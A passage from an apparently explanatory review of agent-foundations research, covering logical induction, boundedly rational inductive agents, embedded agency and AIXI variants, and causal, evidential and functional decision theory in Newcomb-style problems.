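If her price is always 6 cents, the trader buys instead.

100 × $1 − 1,000 × $0.06 = $40

At 10 cents, neither strategy makes money.

The trader has to sell one contract at a time, waiting for each to settle before it sells the next, so that it never has more than 85 cents at risk. If it sold one every day, its possible loss would keep growing. Each contract sold for 15 cents could cost it 85 cents until the deduction settles the digit, so 1,000 unsettled contracts could cost it $850. An unlucky run of 7s at the start can cost it only a limited amount, because the proportion of 7s approaches a tenth, and after that its gains grow without limit, so it exploits her.

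A logical inductor's price for contract n on day n must therefore approach 10 cents. Each contract's price later goes to $0 or $1, when its digit becomes known. For the same reason, a reasoner who gives every remote digit a 91% chance of being a 7 could lose money forever to someone no better at predicting the digits than she is.

### What else the criterion guarantees

*Logical Induction* derives many other results in this way, by describing a trader that would exploit any prices without the property. If the price of a sentence kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high indefinitely, so the price of every sentence must converge. The limiting prices obey the probability axioms, with provable sentences at $1 and disprovable ones at $0. A logical inductor thus approaches the coherent probabilities of an ideal agent, although it need not have them on any particular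 day.

The price of a contract on a sentence can't fall to zero unless the axioms refute the sentence. If it did, a trader could buy one contract at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, a third at 12.5 cents or less, and so on. The trader would spend at most $1 in total but end up with an unlimited number of contracts, each of which might still be worth $1.

Logical inductors can also become confident in claims before they are proved. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input but takes longer and longer to run as the inputs grow, and no single proof covers all the inputs. Running the program on input n proves that its output there is 0, 1 or 2, but this might take a million years for n = 1,000. The probability that a logical inductor assigns to that claim on day n nevertheless approaches 1 as n grows. *Logical Induction* compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who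 could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of the earlier ones.

The price of the general claim, that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on *every* input, stays below $1 forever because the axioms don't prove it. In 1964 Gaifman proposed that a good reasoner's confidence in a generalization should approach certainty as she sees all its instances. No computable method can do this and also have coherent probabilities in the limit, so logical induction, whose probabilities are coherent in the limit, does not meet Gaifman's condition.

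### How long the long run is

These results concern what happens eventually. *Logical Induction* proves that changing the prices on any finite number of days does not affect whether a sequence of prices is a logical inductor. A reasoner could price every contract at 91 cents for the first billion days, then switch to the prices of a logical inductor, and still satisfy the criterion. So the criterion does not determine what probability someone should assign when she has a single bet to make tonight, and the two people at the start of this section could both satisfy it.

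The wait can be extremely long. Suppose the trader in the pi example sells its first contract, which concerns digit number 1,048,576, on day 20, and the deduction takes a million days to settle it. (A "day" is only a step in the calculation.) The trader's next contract concerns a digit whose position is 2 to the power of a million, a number over 300,000 digits long. If settling that contract takes about as many days as there are digits to compute, the trader will never make its third trade in practice. This trader keeps the proof simple, and a cleverer one might profit sooner, but the theorem requires only that the gains come eventually. There is also no way to calculate, in general, how long to wait. A program that could compute, for every theorem, a day after which its price stays close to $1 could be used to decide which sentences are theorems, and no program can do that.

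*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* argues that logical induction has three gaps as a theory of bounded reasoning. Logical induction sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with given resources can achieve, and it gives no usable estimate of how much computation a particular task needs. It also has no way to direct the reasoner's limited computation to the questions that matter for a decision.

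*Logical Induction* acknowledges that its algorithm is impractical. It compares the algorithm to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out but which resembles many practical methods of combining forecasts. Soares and Fallenstein had already defended such research with an example from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal method that searches the tree of all possible continuations. The full tree is far too large to build, but chess programmers needed the idea of it. The example is a good reason to look for an ideal method of reasoning under logical uncertainty, but it is little evidence that logical induction is the right one.

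### From belief to choice

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but does not choose acts. Having an agent maximize expected utility with the inductor's prices does not give a satisfactory theory of choice, because the prices can be unreasonable for acts that the agent doesn't take. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) therefore applies the idea of testing and competition directly to choices.

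Their agent faces an endless series of decision problems. In each round t it chooses one option from a finite set, estimates the reward it will get, and receives a reward r between 0 and 1. It tries to maximize only the current round's reward. The theory assigns no reward to options the agent did not choose.

The agent also considers a list of hypotheses, such as all those computable within some time limit. Each hypothesis specifies a recommended option and a promised reward in each round. An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions.

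1. It does not overestimate. Its average estimate, minus its average reward, is at most zero in the limit.
2. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested that hypothesis by following its recommendations, and found it wanting. The sum of r minus the promised reward, over the tests, must go to minus infinity as the agent goes on rejecting the hypothesis.

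Neither condition constrains an agent much without the other. An agent could meet the first condition by always estimating zero, however badly it chose. The second rules this out, because hypotheses that make modest promises and keep them would continue to outbid such an agent.

Suppose that in each round t the agent can take either a fixed sum x, which varies from round to round, or the binary digit of pi in position 2ᵗ. One hypothesis always recommends the fixed sum and promises exactly x. Because this promise is always kept, the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and its estimates must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits are unpredictable for the agent, following this hypothesis yields 0.5 on average, so the agent's estimates must eventually be at least 0.49. The same holds for any other promise below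 0.5. In the limit, the agent must therefore estimate at least x or one half, whichever is greater, and since it may not overestimate, it must actually earn that much on average. It can do so only by taking the digit when x is below one half and the fixed sum when x is above it, in all but a negligible fraction of rounds.

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. In each round, every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Each also receives a small allowance, for example 1/(t × i²) in round t for the i-th hypothesis on the list. Any one hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity, so it can always recover enough wealth to compete again, while the total allowance per round shrinks to zero.

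The theory also handles a problem that logically omniscient agents cannot. An agent chooses between a sure reward of one half and an option that pays 1 if the agent's own program takes the sure reward in this problem, and 0 otherwise. Whichever one the agent knows it will take, the other is better, so it can't both know what it will do and choose what it knows to be best. A boundedly rational inductive agent finds that it gets nothing whenever it takes the second option, and learns to take the sure reward almost always.

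In a repeated version of Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor, the agent learns to take one box. A hypothesis that recommends one-boxing and predicts a reward of $1 million is right every time, and the agent can match that income only by one-boxing. A causal decision theorist may well object that the theory gets this result by ignoring what the other option would have paid. Standard theories of learning from repeated choices do count those rewards. Their goal is to minimize regret, the difference between what the agent got and what it could have got. If regret is calculated with the contents of the box held fixed, a one-boxer could have had an extra $1,000 every time, while a two-boxer who keeps finding the box empty has zero regret. Oesterheld and colleagues reject minimizing regret as a requirement, partly because it can lead an agent to minimize its actual rewards. That reason is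 close to the one-boxer's complaint about causal decision theory, and someone who rejects that complaint has no reason to accept it as an argument against minimizing regret.

When two such agents play a game against each other, the theory permits a wide range of outcomes and does not predict which will occur. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, an agent can guarantee itself 1 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two boundedly rational inductive agents can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives both more than 1. They might cooperate only one time in a hundred, or nearly always, even though each cares only about the present round and so has no reason to fear later punishment.

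Oesterheld and colleagues' theory is no better than logical induction at advising on a single bet. It requires the agent to learn to treat distant binary digits of pi as even bets, but not to do so from the start. Oesterheld and colleagues hold that no theory could tell people at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

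### Rivals whose computing power also grows

Guarantees in the limit describe an agent that has more and more time to think. Researchers in agent foundations disagree about how much these guarantees matter if other agents are gaining computing power too. Some argue that other agents are the most important part of most environments, so a theory should cover the case where all agents gain computing power together, and not only the case where one outgrows its environment. Others reply that a logical inductor can remain well calibrated even among stronger reasoners.

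The reply is correct under certain conditions. Suppose a much more powerful program outputs 0 or 1 each day, and a logical inductor sets a price for a contract that pays $1 if that day's output is 1. If the inductor can learn each output before pricing the next, *Logical Induction* proves that no efficient test will find a lasting bias in its prices. For example, the inductor can't keep setting a price of 80 cents forever on outputs that are 1 only half the time.

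Without such prompt feedback, the guarantee is weaker. *Logical Induction* describes a series in which the truth of the first sentence depends on one remote digit of pi, that of the next ten on another digit, that of the next hundred on a third, and so on. One half is a sensible probability for each sentence. But many billions of false sentences may follow a billion true ones, and the reasoner will look badly calibrated for most of that time. A more powerful rival could create such runs on purpose.

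Good calibration also doesn't protect a reasoner from losing money. The criterion rules out exploitation only by efficiently computable traders. A rival with enough time to compute the digits of pi could buy contracts only on the digits that are in fact 7s, at about 10 cents each, and make unlimited gains. More computing power would protect the reasoner against that rival, unless the rival's power grew at least as fast.

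Boundedly rational inductive agents have a related difficulty. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, an agent that covers every hypothesis computable within a certain time limit can't itself be computed within that limit. If two agents have the same limit, neither can have an exact simulation of the other among its hypotheses. However powerful the other is, each can still count on the reward it could secure whatever the other did. In the prisoner's dilemma above, that reward is 1, the payoff for mutual defection.

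## Agents that are part of the world they act on

A logical inductor has limited computing power, but its definition doesn't make it part of the world it reasons about. Real agents are physical parts of the world they act on. A person's brain obeys the same physics as the table in front of her, and anyone with access to a program can copy it, read it or switch off the computer running it. *Embedded Agency* describes what a theory of such agents would have to explain.

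### Inside and outside the game

Demski and Garrabrant introduce the idea with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He learns about the game only from the screen and affects it only through the controller, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to pictures. He can keep in mind every game he might be playing and work out what any series of button presses would do in each. He is uncertain only about which game it is. His brain is not part of the game, so he never has to think about himself.

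"Embedded Agency" describes an agent, Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to change. Her choice of action is itself a fact about that world, and she will take only one action, so she has no function that gives an outcome for each action she might take. She is also too small to store an accurate model of everything around her.

An embedded agent, such as Emmy, has four features.

1. It has no well-defined input and output channels.
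2. It is smaller than its world.
3. It can reason about itself and improve itself.
4. It consists of the same kind of parts as the rest of the world.

The features overlap. For example, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of her. If two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, it is unclear whether the program's output is the movement of one robot or of both. The same question arises in Newcomb's problem and in the prisoner's dilemma against a copy.

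Each feature also causes its own problem. Because the agent is small, her hypotheses do not include the true description of the world, but many guarantees about Bayesian learning assume that they do. Because she can reason about herself, she may be able to prove what she will do, which makes it hard to evaluate the alternatives. And because she has parts, a part to which she assigns a subgoal, such as making money, may end up working against her.

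### AIXI

Demski and Garrabrant's formal model of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as an ideal reinforcement learner, an agent that learns to obtain rewards. At each step AIXI performs an act and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that might be producing its percepts. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program starts with about a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit one. AIXI discards the programs that conflict with its percepts so far, and chooses the act with the highest expected total reward up to some final step m. At step k, its act is

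aₖ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The maxima are over acts, and the sums before the bracket are over percepts. The last sum is over every program q that outputs the percepts e₁ … eₘ when given the acts a₁ … aₘ.

Acts appear in this formula only as inputs to the programs. No program describes what produces them, so AIXI never treats its own acts as evidence about the world. The maxima over later acts assume that AIXI will still be there to choose. It can consider a world in which rewards stop after someone damages its computer, but not one in which the damage changes how it chooses. AIXI is also uncomputable, while its hypotheses are all computable programs, so none of them can contain AIXI itself or a second AIXI.

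### Causal and evidential rules for a series of choices

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, treat the agent as partly embedded in her world. They add a state s, hidden from the agent, that may influence both her acts and her percepts. In Newcomb's problem, s is whether the opaque box is full. The agent's model of the world, μ, assigns a positive probability to each of her own acts given each hidden state, as EDT requires.

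Suppose the agent has a history h of past acts and percepts and is considering an act a. It predicts the next percept by averaging over the hidden states, and each decision theory assigns those states different probabilities.

- The action-evidential rule uses μ(s | h, a), so the act she is about to perform counts as evidence.
- The policy-evidential rule uses μ(s | h, a, π), where π is the rest of her plan, including what she would do in situations that may never arise. It also conditions on π when predicting the percept from the hidden state.
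- The causal rule uses μ(s | h), so only the past counts as evidence.

CDT has only one sequential version, because intervening on future acts gives no evidence about the present. Everitt and colleagues prove that a policy-based causal rule makes the same predictions as the one above.

In one example from Everitt and colleagues, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent initially thinks the box is as likely to be full as empty. They measure value in dollars.

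| Plan | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, then take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

The two evidential rules assign different values to looking and then taking one box. The decision to look is no evidence about the contents, and once the agent has looked, her choice of boxes can't be evidence either, so the action-evidential value is $500,000. Under the policy-evidential rule, her plan to take one box is already evidence that the box is full. But she would not carry out this plan, because once she saw the million she would prefer to take both boxes and get $1,001,000. Everitt and colleagues allow only plans that the agent would still follow when the time came, so both kinds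 of evidential agent refuse to look. A causal agent takes both boxes and doesn't care whether she looks.

In another variant, the agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction for a contract that fines her $2,000 if she takes both boxes. The causal agent signs, because she then expects $700,000 instead of $501,000. The evidential agents refuse because they already expect $990,000 without the contract.

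The evidential rules can also recommend different acts. Suppose a parasite makes people more likely to pet kittens, and the agent can pay a doctor to test for it and remove it. Everitt and colleagues report that the policy-evidential agent skips the doctor, because her plan not to pet any kitten she meets is already evidence that she is healthy. The action-evidential agent goes to the doctor, because she has no such evidence until she meets a kitten.

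The causal agent's choice depends on what the modeller puts in the hidden state. Suppose the modeller replaces the hidden contents of the box with a random draw at the moment of choice, and keeps the probability of each percept given each act the same. The evidential agents' choices don't change, but the causal agent now takes one box. A causal decision theorist would say the new model is false, since the money was in the box all along. That reply is reasonable, but it relies on knowing the causal structure, and Everitt and colleagues say there is no general principle for deciding what belongs in the hidden state.

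They also concede that neither kind of agent is fully part of its world. When an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a program with her own source code, the two choices must logically match, but a causal graph does not represent that connection. An evidential agent could capture the correlation by treating the shared program as a hidden state, but her model would then treat a logical fact as a statistical one.

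### Putting AIXI inside its world

The most direct way to embed AIXI is to have it predict its own acts along with its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call this agent joint AIXI. Each of its hypotheses is a process that generates the whole sequence of acts and percepts. When it considers an act, it gives more weight to hypotheses under which that act was likely, so it follows a form of the action-evidential rule. Wyeth and Hutter write that researchers had usually assumed this approach fails, but nobody had proved it.

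One example is a very simple world in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. For some infinite sequences of choices, the probability the joint model gives to the reward matching the choice keeps falling short of 1 by at least some fixed amount. The probability it gives to the whole series of correct rewards therefore shrinks towards zero, while ordinary AIXI's stays above a fixed positive number.

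Joint AIXI's planning is harder to compute than anything its hypotheses describe, so none of those hypotheses generates the history the agent actually produces. Because the usual guarantees for Bayesian learning do not cover this case, Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst possible sequence of acts.

Rescaling the probabilities solves part of the problem. The model's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one because some hypotheses stop producing output. Rescaling them to add up to one lets the model learn every deterministic environment, whatever the agent does. In the simple world above, the missing probability had therefore gone to the possibility that the sequence would stop, not to the wrong reward. Whether rescaling also works for random environments is an open problem, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

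Joint AIXI might still choose well despite these results. The sequences it fails to predict are uncomputable ones picked to make it fail, and it might never produce them.

Wyeth and Hutter prefer reflective AIXI, an approach developed by researchers at MIRI. Its hypotheses are machines that can consult a "reflective oracle", which answers questions about the probable outputs of machines that consult the same oracle. Reflective AIXI is itself such a machine, so its hypotheses can include worlds that contain it, and its acts need not be treated as the choices of an adversary. But it still has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how it would handle improving itself. At the other extreme, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a model in which the agent is only a collection of bits in the environment's computation. Their model seems to include every problem of embeddedness,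 but Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

### One's own acts as evidence about a copy

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, develop the reflective approach for worlds with several agents. They call an agent decoupled if its hypotheses are about an environment outside it, and embedded if they are about whole universes that include it. A decoupled agent changes the weight w of an environment ν only when it receives a percept e:

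new w(ν) = w(ν) · ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a)

Here ξ is the average of the agent's hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities. An embedded agent also changes the weight of a universe λ when it performs an act a:

new w(λ) = w(λ) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

The function ρ is again the weighted average. The agent then updates on the percept as well.

The prisoner's dilemma against a copy shows the difference this makes. As before, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose a decoupled agent thinks the copy is equally likely to cooperate or defect, whatever she does. She then expects 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, so she defects.

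Suppose an embedded agent starts with these probabilities for four universes.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| Agent defects | 0.01 | 0.49 |

She also gives the copy even odds of cooperating. But if she cooperates, she rules out the bottom row, and the probability that the copy cooperates rises to 0.49/0.50, or 0.98. If she defects, it falls to 0.02.

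Cooperating: 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 0 = 1.96

Defecting: 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.04

So she cooperates. Universes in which the two choices differ still have a small probability because Meulemans and colleagues require the agent's model to give every possible history a nonzero probability.

Embeddedness alone does not produce this result. If the same agent used the causal rule, she would not update on the act she was considering, so she would still put the copy's chance of cooperating at one half and would defect, like the decoupled agent. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential rule partly because it allows new forms of cooperation and partly because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities. Neither reason would persuade a causal decision theorist that cooperating is rational. Meulemans and colleagues also note that a decoupled agent could behave exactly the same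 way if she were certain of a single environment in which the other player's move responded to hers. The only difference would be that the decoupled agent believed her act influenced the copy.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that an embedded agent should expect others to resemble her. If simpler universes are more probable, a universe that runs one program twice is, all else being equal, more probable than one that runs two unrelated programs, because its description needs to include only one program. They prove that under a prior like AIXI's, extended to whole universes, an agent's policy always carries some information about her environment.

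Meulemans and colleagues also prove that an embedded agent's predictions of its own acts and percepts converge to the correct ones if its prior gives the true universe a positive probability. This condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent, whose policy depends on its prior. Adding a missing universe to the agent's hypotheses may change what it does, and so change which universe is the true one. They meet the condition with reflective oracles, and also with a predictor of their own that can reason about universes whose agents use that same predictor. When several such agents interact repeatedly, each agent's policy becomes approximately optimal given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its acts correlate with the others'.

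### Agents of limited size

The agents in those theorems are idealized. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, study agents that are always smaller than their world. One such world is John Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours, yet suitable patterns can carry out any computation. An agent in this world is a finite pattern that takes in inputs, updates its internal state and produces outputs.

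Because the pattern is finite, it can store only a limited amount, and there are always sequences of inputs and outputs it can't produce. Making it larger changes which sequences it can't produce, but never removes the limit.

Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that such an agent can have a definite boundary. If the cells that determine its next internal state are exactly its input cells, it is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learner in a partly observable environment. So an agent can be part of a larger world and still have input and output channels. But the boundary offers little protection, because this definition counts even a stray pattern that drifts in and destroys the agent as an input. A boundary around one copy of an agent also doesn't settle whether that copy should reason as though it were choosing for the other copies as well.

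The rest of their theory is about learning. They define an agent's "interactivity" as

K(future) − K(future | past)

where K is the length of the shortest program that outputs the agent's inputs and outputs over that period, in the second case with its past behaviour as a starting point. An agent that repeats one act forever scores low because its future is simple, and one that acts at random scores low because its past is no help in predicting its future. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest score an agent can reach depends on its capacity. Using an approximate version of the score, they also prove that any agent that stops learning does worse than it could. They tested neural networks that observed only their own acts. Networks with a common type of nonlinear unit failed to keep up their scores, while linear networks succeeded and did better as they grew, especially when they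 were made deeper.

The result about learning depends heavily on the choice of goal. The approximate score measures how much continued learning improves the agent's predictions, so an agent that stops learning gets zero by definition. An agent with an ordinary goal might do well with a fixed policy in a stable part of a very large world.

### Embeddedness without logical uncertainty, and the reverse

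Embeddedness and logical uncertainty are different properties, though an embedded agent is usually also logically uncertain, because an agent much smaller than her world can work out only a few of the consequences of what she knows about it. *Embedded Agency* lists logical uncertainty as one of several open problems about how a small agent can model a large world, and treats copies of the agent as a separate problem.

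A model can include embeddedness without logical uncertainty. Reflective AIXI can consider worlds that contain it, and its oracle lets it compute what each of its hypotheses predicts. The embedded agent in the copy dilemma didn't know which universe she was in, but she knew what would happen in each one.

A chess program can be logically uncertain without being part of the world it acts on. It has the rules and the full current position, which together determine whether White can force a win, but it may be unable to work out the answer. It is separate from the board because it receives positions and returns moves through fixed channels, and no piece can copy, inspect or damage it.

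## Does standard decision theory assume a boundary between agent and world?

Researchers in agent foundations often object that standard decision theory treats every agent as separate from its world, in the way a chess program is separate from the board.

1. Standard decision theory treats the agent's act as a variable that something outside the world sets.
2. An embedded agent's act is the output of a process that the world contains and that other parts of the world can model.
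3. So an embedded agent who follows standard theory will misjudge what else varies with her act.

The second premise is hard to deny for a person or a robot. The first is less clear, because a theorist can list acts separately from states for convenience, without believing that agents are exempt from physics. The conclusion follows only if the theory also holds fixed something that in fact varies with the act, and some versions of the theory do this while others don't.

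### Four formalisms

In Savage's theory, an act assigns an outcome to every state, so every act must be possible in every state. A state therefore can't specify what the agent will do, or anything that determines it. If "the agent takes one box" were a state, the theory would need an outcome for taking both boxes in that state, and there is none. The agent's uncertainty therefore doesn't cover her own act. Everitt and colleagues apply the term "dualistic" only to Savage's theory, and treat causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) as the two main theories for agents who are not separate from their environment.

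But this boundary does not determine what Savage's agent does in Newcomb's problem. If the states are "box full" and "box empty", taking both boxes is better in either state. The states could instead be "forecast right" and "forecast wrong".

| | Forecast right | Forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act dominates. If the forecast is 99% likely to be right whatever she does, one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so she takes one box. A causal decision theorist will object that these are the wrong states, because the agent's choice affects whether the forecast is right. The objection is reasonable, but it relies on a view about causation that Savage's postulates don't contain. Everitt and colleagues note that Savage's rule needs a probability distribution over outcomes for each act,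 and that in problems like this one it isn't clear what the distribution should be. The rule becomes CDT if the distribution is P(e | do(a)), where e is the outcome and a the act, and EDT if it is P(e | a).

Richard Jeffrey treats an act as a proposition that it is "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases" (quoted in Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, *Cartesian Frames*, 2021). The agent assigns probabilities to her own acts just as she does to the weather, and an act can be evidence about anything, including a copy of her or the state of her brain. The first premise is therefore false of Jeffrey's theory, though the theory doesn't explain how an agent made of ordinary matter would work out which propositions are in her power.

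Having no boundary also causes problems. In a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares call XOR blackmail, the agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor knows whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter demanding $1,000 only if either the rumour is false and she will pay, or the rumour is true and she won't. Once she has the letter, paying is conclusive evidence that there are no termites. An EDT agent therefore pays, although paying has no effect on whether there are termites. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that EDT preserves too many correlations between the act and the world, while CDT preserves too few.

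Newcomb's problem involves two of Lewis's dependency hypotheses. Under one, the agent would get nothing by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both. Under the other, she would get $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,001,000 by taking both. She may well believe that taking both boxes is strong evidence for the first hypothesis, but Lewis deliberately leaves that evidence out of his formula.

Joyce's theory uses the probability of each state on the supposition that the agent performs the act. His representation theorem applies to both causal and evidential decision theory and assumes no boundary between agent and world. If there is a boundary, it comes from the causal interpretation, in which the agent holds fixed whatever her act doesn't cause.

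Pearl's graphs show most clearly where this happens. Everitt and colleagues write the agent's model as a product, with s for the hidden state:

P(s, a, e) = P(s) · P(a | s) · P(e | s, a)

The middle factor describes how the hidden state influences the agent's act, so the model does represent the act as something the world produces. Intervening on the act deletes that factor, which removes the link between the act and the hidden state. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty, and that she will take only that box with probability 0.99 if it is full and 0.01 if it is empty. Conditioning on taking only that box raises the probability that it is full to 0.99, while intervening leaves it at 0.5.

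A causal agent can therefore have an accurate model of how the world produces her choices. She sets part of that model aside only while she compares her options, so the first premise is true only of that step. A common defence of the step is that an act under her direct control shouldn't change her beliefs about things it doesn't affect. An evidential decision theorist can reply that if the act is more likely in some hidden states than in others, it is evidence about those states whether or not she controls it.

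### What a causal decision theorist supposes

Yudkowsky and Soares think this step involves a mistake. They imagine a CDT agent who has just taken both boxes from a perfect predictor and left with $1,000. If someone asks what she would have got by taking one box, she says "nothing", because she holds the contents of the box fixed. Her answer implies that a predictor she knows to be perfect would have been wrong this once. They say she is imagining that her physical act changes while the output of her decision function stays the same. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

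In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz denies that causal decision theorists suppose an agent's action changes while the output of her decision function stays the same. When he considers what would happen if someone took one box, he imagines her decision function outputting "one-box" as well. He says that the theories of Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms certainly don't require an impossible scenario, and that Pearl's plausibly doesn't either.

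Schwarz seems to be right that CDT requires nothing impossible, but his reply leaves a difficulty if the predictor works by running the agent's program. If the program output "two-box" in the predictor's simulation, it can't output "one-box" on the same input a day later. To suppose that the agent one-boxes while holding the forecast fixed, a causal decision theorist has to imagine that she was running a slightly different program from the one the predictor examined, or that her hardware malfunctioned. Either could happen, so the supposition is coherent, but it contradicts her knowledge that the predictor examined the right program and that she runs it reliably. FDT lets her hold that knowledge fixed, but she must instead suppose that the program has an output it doesn't have. Both theories therefore require her to set aside something she knows, and her being a physical part of the world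 doesn't settle which it should be.

Schwarz also appeals to ordinary English. If a normal, empty box is in front of you and the predictor is fallible, we would naturally say that you would get nothing by taking only that box. He grants, citing Terry Horgan, that when the predictor is highly reliable there is another reading on which you would get a million. Such usage is weak evidence about rational choice either way, and Schwarz advises Yudkowsky and Soares to stop making claims about such sentences and state their theory without them.

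Yudkowsky and Soares have a better case in Death in Damascus, which they adapt from Allan Gibbard and William Harper. Death has predicted perfectly whether the agent will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will be waiting for her there. Surviving is worth $1,000,000 to her, and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. If she expects to stay, CDT tells her to flee, and if she expects to flee, it tells her to stay. Under a procedure that Joyce endorses, she settles on a 50.05% probability of staying, where both options look equally good.

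Staying: 0.4995 × $1,000,000 = $499,500

Fleeing: 0.5005 × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $499,500

Now suppose someone offers her, for $1, a truly random coin that Death can't predict. Tossing it to choose a city would give her a real 50% chance of survival. She calculates that the toss is also worth $499,500, so she declines to pay the dollar. (Yudkowsky and Soares give $500,500, apparently because they forgot the cost of fleeing.) She knows that without the coin she will die, but she doesn't use that knowledge when she compares her options. Ahmed has described a similar case, Dicing with Death. Schwarz replies that most causal decision theorists do not think their theory gets it wrong.

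### Physics and mathematics

Demski once tried to show that causal decision theorists can't avoid logical counterfactuals either. He argued that physics is mathematics, so supposing that a physical event had gone differently means supposing that some mathematical fact were different. A causal decision theorist who came to believe that the universe is a mathematical structure should still be able to make decisions, and on this argument she would need to reason about mathematical impossibilities to do so, as an FDT agent does.

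A critic replied that physicists often describe the world as a dynamical system, which is a set of possible states with a rule for getting from each state to the next. One can ask what would follow if the state suddenly changed, without supposing anything false about mathematics. For example, a system might start at 1 and double at every step, giving 1, 2, 4, 8. If something changed the third state to 5, the fourth would be 10, and we can work this out without supposing that twice two is five. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument, saying that it isn't enough to claim that physics is mathematics.

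Demski also gives an example that does not depend on that argument. A robot repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself and tries to learn from experience what causes what. Because the copy's moves always match the robot's, Demski suggests that the robot might find it easier to conclude that it controls the copy directly than to discover that the two programs run on separate, causally independent computers. The robot would then cooperate by following CDT with a mistaken causal graph. Demski concedes that this would be a lucky accident of the robot's methods and not a principled basis for FDT.

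The reply about dynamical systems also has a drawback, because setting the third state to 5 breaks the rule that governs the system. A part of the system that checked every step against the rule would detect the change. For an agent in a deterministic world, the corresponding supposition is that her act breaks the laws of nature.

### Betting on the past

Academic philosophers have studied that supposition at length. Schwarz states the problem in *Decision-making under determinism*. The distant past and the laws of nature are outside an agent's causal control, so it seems CDT should hold both fixed. But if the laws are deterministic, the past and the laws together determine her choice, so CDT cannot vary that choice while holding both fixed.

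The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, turned this into a series of bets. *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson, 2020) discusses one of them, Betting on the Past. In it, P is the proposition that the universe was in a certain state at some past time and that certain laws hold. The agent knows that she is determined to take Bet 2 if P is true and Bet 1 if P is false.

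| | P true | P false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | $1 |
| Bet 2 | $2 | −$10 |

(In their description of the case, Bet 1 loses $1 if P is false, but their table and calculation make it a gain. The recommendations are the same either way.)

Nothing she does can affect P, so a CDT agent uses the same probability p for both bets.

Bet 1: 10p + (1 − p) = 9p + 1

Bet 2: 2p − 10(1 − p) = 12p − 10

Bet 1's expected value is higher by 11 − 3p dollars, which is at least $8 for any p, so she takes it. But she knows she can't win the $10, because if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she gets $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she gets $2. Ahmed concludes that CDT recommends the wrong bet.

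Sandgren and Williamson agree about the bet but want to keep two-boxing. Under their "Selective Causal Decision Theory", the agent ignores any combination of act and state that would violate the laws. For each act, she then rescales the probabilities of the remaining states to add up to one and calculates the expected utility as usual. Here only "P false" remains for Bet 1, so that bet is worth $1, and only "P true" remains for Bet 2, so that bet is worth $2. She therefore takes Bet 2. In Newcomb's problem with an ordinary, fallible predictor, no combination violates the laws, so she still takes both boxes.

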